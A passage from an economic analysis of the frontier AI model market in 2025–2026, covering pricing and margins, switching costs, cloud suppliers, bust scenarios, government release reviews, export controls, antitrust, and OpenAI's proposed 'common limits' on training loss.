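This can happen without the leader lowering the price of its old model. In 2025 closed models mostly stayed at their launch prices until customers left for newer models. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open models.

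In July 2026, by Palihapitiya's figures, Anthropic could still charge 112 times as much per token as Chinese developers. But the leading providers then began to cut prices. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6 and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus 5.5. It puts the cost to Anthropic's revenue growth at about $600 million.

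Kharazian found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell by 21 percent in a single month. Price cuts on individual models probably explain much of the fall, because the share of spending that went to the most expensive models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) rose from 67.7 to 69.5 percent. A shift to cheaper models would have lowered that share.

Total AI spending grew by 1.65 percent that month. If spending on tokens grew at the same rate, businesses used nearly 30 percent more tokens for almost the same money. Some of the growth in token use would have happened without the lower prices, so the price cuts may have left providers with less revenue than they would otherwise have had.

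### How much room is there to cut prices?

Anthropic entered this price competition with very wide margins. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), it had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Its gross margin was therefore 85 percent, and Kahn's growth rates imply that it was only about 12 percent a year earlier. The cost of a given capability was falling sharply throughout that time, so falling prices for old models didn't stop Anthropic from earning more on its new ones.

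A markup of nearly seven times cost is far above the 1.5 times that the Cournot formula gives for three identical firms. Either customers saw important differences between the models or the providers had too few chips to undercut one another, and probably both were true.

Gross margin excludes research, for which Anthropic spent a further $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure. The table shows what would have happened if Anthropic had charged half as much, assuming the cost of serving customers rises in proportion to usage.

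| Billions of dollars | Actual, first half of 2026 | Half the price, same usage | Half the price, twice the usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 8.1 | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Research computing | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Left for salaries and everything else | 4.2 | −4.0 | 1.8 |

At half the price, Anthropic would still have earned far more from each customer than it spent serving them, but it could no longer have paid for its research unless usage had grown a great deal. Providers are therefore in financial trouble long before prices fall to marginal cost, and one that cuts research to save money risks losing the quality that lets it charge more.

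Demand seems to follow quality closely. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing by the company's standards. Mowshowitz blames a period when users disliked several Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though some people blame the season. Growth of 45 percent still suggests that the weaker models slowed Anthropic down without driving away most of its customers.

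### Do more users make a better model?

A provider could keep its customers if their use of its model improved it. More users would give the provider more training data, which would make the model better and attract more users. Google's search engine benefited from a loop like this.

In search, clicks are a simple signal of which results people prefer. If 100 people see a result and half click on it, the uncertainty in the measured click rate is about five percentage points. With 10,000 people, it is about half a point. A search engine with 100 times as many users as a rival can therefore tell which of two similar results people prefer when the rival can't, and use this to reorder the results automatically.

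Asoni and colleagues find that the loop is weaker for AI models, because conversations are much more complex than clicks. Someone who stops writing to a chatbot may have found the answer or given up. A lawyer may discover a mistake in a contract weeks later and never mention it. This makes it hard to build a system that learns from conversations automatically. Asoni and colleagues add that models can get worse if developers repeatedly train them on text that earlier models wrote.

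Free services gave the big internet platforms another advantage that AI providers mostly lack, because a newcomer couldn't undercut a free search engine but can undercut a chatbot that charges $20 a month. One of the researchers later joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and the other three have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases.

The record since then supports them. In April 2026 OpenAI had nearly five times as many paying consumers in the United States as Anthropic, yet Anthropic took first place on Epoch AI's index in June. Other advantages could have made up for Anthropic's smaller supply of conversations, but its lead shows that having more conversations wasn't decisive.

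Business customers add less to the feedback loop than their spending suggests, because AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data, as Egan and colleagues note. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from customers whose data it mostly can't train on.

Agents could strengthen the loop. When a model writes code, the user's tests pass or fail, and the user keeps or discards the change. This feedback is much closer to a click than an ordinary conversation is. But the most valuable examples come from businesses, so a provider would first have to persuade them to share their data, perhaps in return for a discount.

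### Memory, integrations and agents

Asoni and colleagues warn that the loop could also return if providers use personal data to tailor their models to each customer. If a provider knew a customer well enough, a rival's equally good model could seem worse to that customer.

Google is trying something like this. At the start of 2026, Lisa reports, it began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. A rival can match Gemini's ability without having this data, although customers may be able to give it access to some of it. In Egan and colleagues' model, such a service should strengthen people's taste for one provider. They found that this taste was still weak, but their data cover only the first few months of Google's service.

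The cost to a business of switching providers includes rewriting instructions, testing the results, checking security and retraining staff. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model and moving to a rival would cost $100,000. If it expects to use the rival's model for two years, it gains from switching once the rival is more than 5 percent cheaper. If it expects a better model to replace the rival's after six months, the rival has to be more than 20 percent cheaper. Rapid progress can therefore keep customers with their current provider, because the savings don't last long enough to pay for the move. But a company also has to test each new model from its existing provider, so only the additional work of changing providers should count as a switching cost.

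Agents can raise or lower the cost of switching models. According to Menlo Ventures, they now account for 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. A business that has built a long chain of tasks around one model's behavior has more to retest than one whose employees only ask questions. But an employee may resist learning a new chatbot, while software can send its next request to a different model as soon as someone changes the settings. Coding agents can also make switching cheaper by doing some of the rewriting.

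Providers can also create switching costs through contracts. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices if they commit to a minimum spend for several years. A customer that has promised to spend $8 million a year saves nothing by moving that work to a cheaper rival. The discounts lower Anthropic's margin, and so far they have secured little committed spending relative to its revenue. In June 2026 its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than its revenue in the second quarter alone.

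## How suppliers, investors and governments shape the market

Providers buy computing under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, often from companies that own shares in them, compete with them, or both. Suppliers, lenders and governments can therefore change the number of providers even if the pace of each provider's research stays the same.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Nvidia designs most of the chips that providers use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and Google and Amazon also design chips. The table shows the ties these companies had announced by the end of 2025, along with their own models.

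| Company | Supplies | Leading providers it had agreed to fund | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips and cloud | Anthropic | Gemini |
| Amazon | Chips and cloud | Anthropic | Nova, and now Ergo |
| Microsoft | Cloud | OpenAI, Anthropic | MAI |
| Nvidia | Chips | OpenAI, Anthropic | Nemotron |

In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined three of these ties in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*: Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The investors received shares, rights to some revenue and, in some cases, a say in the provider's decisions. The providers promised to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled staff, make it costly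 for a provider to change clouds, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a rival.

These terms favour investors that own clouds. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion and the provider spends $6 billion of it on the investor's services, which cost $4.2 billion to supply. The investor makes a $1.8 billion profit on those services, so it has in effect paid $8.2 billion for a $10 billion stake, a discount that an ordinary fund can't get.

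Since the FTC's report, the ties have become less exclusive and more numerous. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. It kept about 27 percent of OpenAI, which agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. A provider with several suppliers is harder to cut off, but all the leading providers now depend on the same few companies.

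Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, considers cloud owners most likely to win because they profit from other developers' demand and can afford to lose money for years. Gahntz likewise finds that chip and computing suppliers do well in all four of his scenarios.

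A supplier gains by cutting off a rival only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the supplier's own product. Suppose that one business customer earns Anthropic $50 a month, and that Google earns $12 on the computing Anthropic buys to serve it. If Google stops supplying Anthropic, it loses $12 a month for each such customer that leaves Anthropic and gains $50 for each of those that moves to Gemini. Cutting off Anthropic is therefore profitable only if more than 24 percent of the departing customers choose Gemini.

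Menlo Ventures estimates that Google receives 9 of the 45 percentage points of business spending that don't go to Anthropic. If customers leaving Anthropic split the same way, 20 percent would choose Gemini, and Google would lose money. If Google also owned 10 percent of Anthropic, it would lose another $5 for each customer who left, and the share it needs to break even would rise to 34 percent. But the stake would also give Google slightly less reason to compete for Anthropic's customers.

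This restraint is weaker when chips are scarce, because Google could rent the same chips to someone else and lose little by refusing Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to rely on its long contracts and its other suppliers.

A supplier can also undercut its customers. Suppose the computing for a million tokens costs Google $1, and Google rents it out for $1.40. If Google charges $1.30 for Gemini, it covers that cost, while a provider that rents from Google loses money at that price. But if other customers are waiting for the chips, Google gives up $1.40 in rent to earn $1.30. Undercutting is therefore cheapest for Google when it has idle chips.

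### What a financial bust would do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts how American railways consolidated after the panic of 1873. J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. Another panic struck in 1893, so the first can't account for all of this consolidation.

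Some AI companies could survive a bust much better than others. Fortune (2026) notes that the big technology companies have paid for much of their AI investment out of profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise outside money. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue, so if investors stopped funding it, it would have to cut spending by more than half to break even. Anthropic nearly covered its operating costs that quarter, but it can't cancel most of its infrastructure contracts.

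A company with cash could then buy a struggling provider. If Google took over OpenAI's share of business spending on programming interfaces, the effective number of sellers would fall from about 2.5 to 2.2 on Menlo Ventures' estimates. Competition authorities would normally resist such a merger, but American law allows a "failing firm" defence if the struggling provider would otherwise close and no buyer less harmful to competition is available.

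A bust could also make room for newcomers by lowering the price of computing, but only if that price falls by a larger percentage than customers' spending does. In the earlier Cournot calculation, the market had room for 2.9 firms that each spend as much as Anthropic. If the price of computing halved and customers spent a quarter less, that number would rise to 3.5. If customers' spending also halved, it would stay at 2.9.

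Newcomers would also have to acquire the surplus chips. If the big cloud companies own the chips, they can keep them for their own models. If lenders repossess them, the same companies may be the highest bidders. Chips also lose value much faster than railway track. If new chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, a dollar buys 2.7 times as much after three years. A newcomer that bought cheap chips in a bust would soon need new ones.

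Princeton CITP argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of past booms are absent this time, but suggests that open-weight models could be a useful legacy of this one. Weights don't wear out, and any company could build on them after their developer failed. The models would still fall behind the frontier unless someone paid to develop newer ones.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and pay for research that companies stop funding. This would help newcomers if they could get access on reasonable terms. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff calls on Congress to rule out bailouts, pointing to opaque debts and warning that investors may be counting on a rescue. Ruling out bailouts would deny large providers the cheaper loans that come with an implicit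 government guarantee. It could also force a failing provider to sell quickly to a larger rival.

Wheeler's argument is stronger for companies competing at the frontier, which each need tens of billions of dollars a year. The argument about cheap computing is stronger for followers, which can stay within months of the frontier for far less. A bust could therefore leave fewer leaders and more followers.

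### Release reviews and withdrawals

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). At the frontier's usual pace, a 30-day delay is equivalent to a little over one point of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

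If a review delays new models from all the leading American providers by 30 days, the providers' order stays the same. A follower that develops its own methods gets a month closer to the models on sale. A follower that trains on the outputs of the leaders' models gains less, because it has to wait for those models too. The leaders can use the new models in their own research during the review, which partly offsets their lost sales. Chinese developers that release weights from China don't have to wait. A short review therefore mildly favours followers, especially foreign ones.

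A long or unpredictable review could favour the leaders instead. A large provider can rely on revenue from its older models while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes it harder for a newcomer to prepare.

The government can also remove a model that is already on sale. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement. During these interventions, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published proposals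 for regulation within about five weeks of one another (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

The withdrawal hurt Anthropic, which had just taken first place, and for 19 days its rivals did not have to compete with its best models. It did no obvious lasting damage, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the following quarter. But it gave customers a reason to keep a second provider, or a copy of an open-weight model that no government can switch off.

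### China's export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

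If China stopped new open-weight releases, customers elsewhere would face a much longer lag behind the closed models, because the best American open model is nearly twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. If China licensed new releases quickly, little would change, and Chinese developers could still reach foreign customers online.

Strict controls would push the industry towards separate national markets, as American limits on chip exports to China already do. Separate markets can raise prices substantially without reducing the number of providers worldwide. In the first row of the earlier Cournot table, a single world market supports four firms, which charge 1.33 times marginal cost. If that market split into two closed blocs with half the spending each, each bloc could support two firms. There would still be four firms in the world, but each customer could choose between only two,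 and the price would rise to twice marginal cost.

### Antitrust remedies

Competition authorities can try to keep the market open by limiting exclusive deals. In September 2025 a US court barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, browser and Gemini app, although the case was originally about search. The ruling helps other providers compete for places on phones and browsers. It helps providers of products that consumers already want, such as ChatGPT, more than it helps little-known developers.

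The government had filed that case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. In *Too little, too late*, Bill Baer and Tom Wheeler argue that after-the-fact enforcement can't keep up with fast-moving technology markets. A case that takes five years is useless against a lead that lasts only months, but it could still matter for a longer-lasting advantage, such as control of computing or distribution.

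Gahntz favours rules that would apply whichever scenario comes true. The rules would require interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, and make it cheaper to move between clouds. Governments could also use their own purchases to support alternatives and attach conditions to public spending on AI. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, are more concerned about companies that build applications on models. They argue that control of the underlying infrastructure will determine whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build these applications.

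Interoperability helps followers by making it cheaper to switch. In the earlier example, a company that expected to use a new model for only six months needed a rival to be more than 20 percent cheaper. If common standards halved the cost of switching, the threshold would fall to 10 percent.

Easier switching lowers the margins that pay for training, so interoperability could lower prices for customers but make it harder for the weakest frontier provider to survive. Opening the cloud market to competition has less of this problem because it can lower providers' costs as well as their prices.

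*After the AI Crash* also calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated commercial and investment banking. A similar separation could stop cloud companies from also selling models. This would remove their incentive to favour their own models, but it could also remove Google from the market, unless its model business could cover its own costs. Google is one of the three leading providers and the one best able to survive a bust.

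### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on log-perplexity (loss). Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. If loss kept falling at OpenAI's recent rate of 0.156 a year, a model series would cross that range in under seven weeks.

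OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that shared rules are necessary to keep careful companies from falling behind. As an example, they said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

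Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion a year if both slowed down and $7 billion if both raced ahead. If only one raced, it would earn $15 billion and the other $3 billion. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn less than if both had slowed down. A promise to stop at a limit therefore gives little assurance without enforcement.

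Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan welcomed a shared measure but objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Loss measures only the first stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and keep improving its models in the second.

A limit on loss per token would also affect companies differently depending on how they split text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose both companies' models have a total loss of 900 on the same passage, which OpenAI splits into 1,300 tokens and Anthropic into 1,700. The models predict the passage equally well, but OpenAI's loss is 0.69 per token and Anthropic's is 0.53. A minimum of 0.6 per token would therefore stop only Anthropic. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would avoid this.

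### Who would gain from a limit?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose first stage of training reached the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading closed models, a limit on loss would cut their progress from 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies under a limit would probably work harder on the second stage of training.

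Suppose a follower is 8 points behind the leader, both would improve by 14 points a year without a rule, and any limit is set at the leader's present level. The table shows their positions two years later.

| Rule | Gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 points | 7 months |
| Limit on loss only | 4 points | 7 months |
| Limit on overall capability | None | None |
| Everyone limited to 7 points a year | 8 points | 14 months |

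A limit on overall capability closes the gap because the follower keeps improving after the leader stops. A limit on loss closes only about half of the gap, since the leader keeps improving by other means. A limit on everyone's speed leaves the capability gap unchanged but doubles the time by which the follower lags. If the follower relies on copying, it may catch up more slowly than the table shows, because it has less and less left to copy once the leader stops.

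Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed speed limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five principles for legislation, as a way to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Their effect on competition would depend on whether they applied only to the leading developers or to all developers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed slowing it. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) describes critics who fear that a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as many others are trying to catch up. This fear is most justified if a limit holds followers back before they reach the frontier, or if the safety requirements are expensive. A compliance bill of $200 million a year would add less than 1 percent to Anthropic's estimated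 $24 billion of spending on research and training compute, but it would have added about a third to Zhipu's total costs at their early 2025 rate.

A limit on model capabilities could narrow the gap between leading models while protecting their developers from new competitors. This would happen if the limit stopped the leaders at about the same level and only companies with costly safeguards could approach that level. The leaders would not need to spend as much to outdo one another, so their profits could rise. Open access to the tests and safety methods would make this less likely, because newcomers could qualify more cheaply.

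The limit would also have to bind foreign developers. If only American companies stopped at the limit, a Chinese developer four months behind could reach it in about four months and then pass it. Amodei's first essay therefore proposes coordination among companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt at global coordination.

### The competition-law question

US competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals not to build better products could be one. A safety motive may not justify such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering. In 2021 the European Commission fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they could have done better.

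Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

The legal risk depends on how the companies adopt a limit. A company can stop by itself without making an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan roughly this way, with each company individually committing to common limits. But if companies negotiate the limit and stop only because their rivals have promised to, a court could treat their separate announcements as an agreement. A law that set the limit would largely avoid this problem, because the government would be imposing it. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, even if it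 would hurt their competitors.

Sharing measurements carries a smaller risk of the same kind. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Rivals could use the scores to compete harder, or to work out how much they can slow down without losing their place. Publishing the figures is safer than exchanging them in private, because customers and regulators can see them too.
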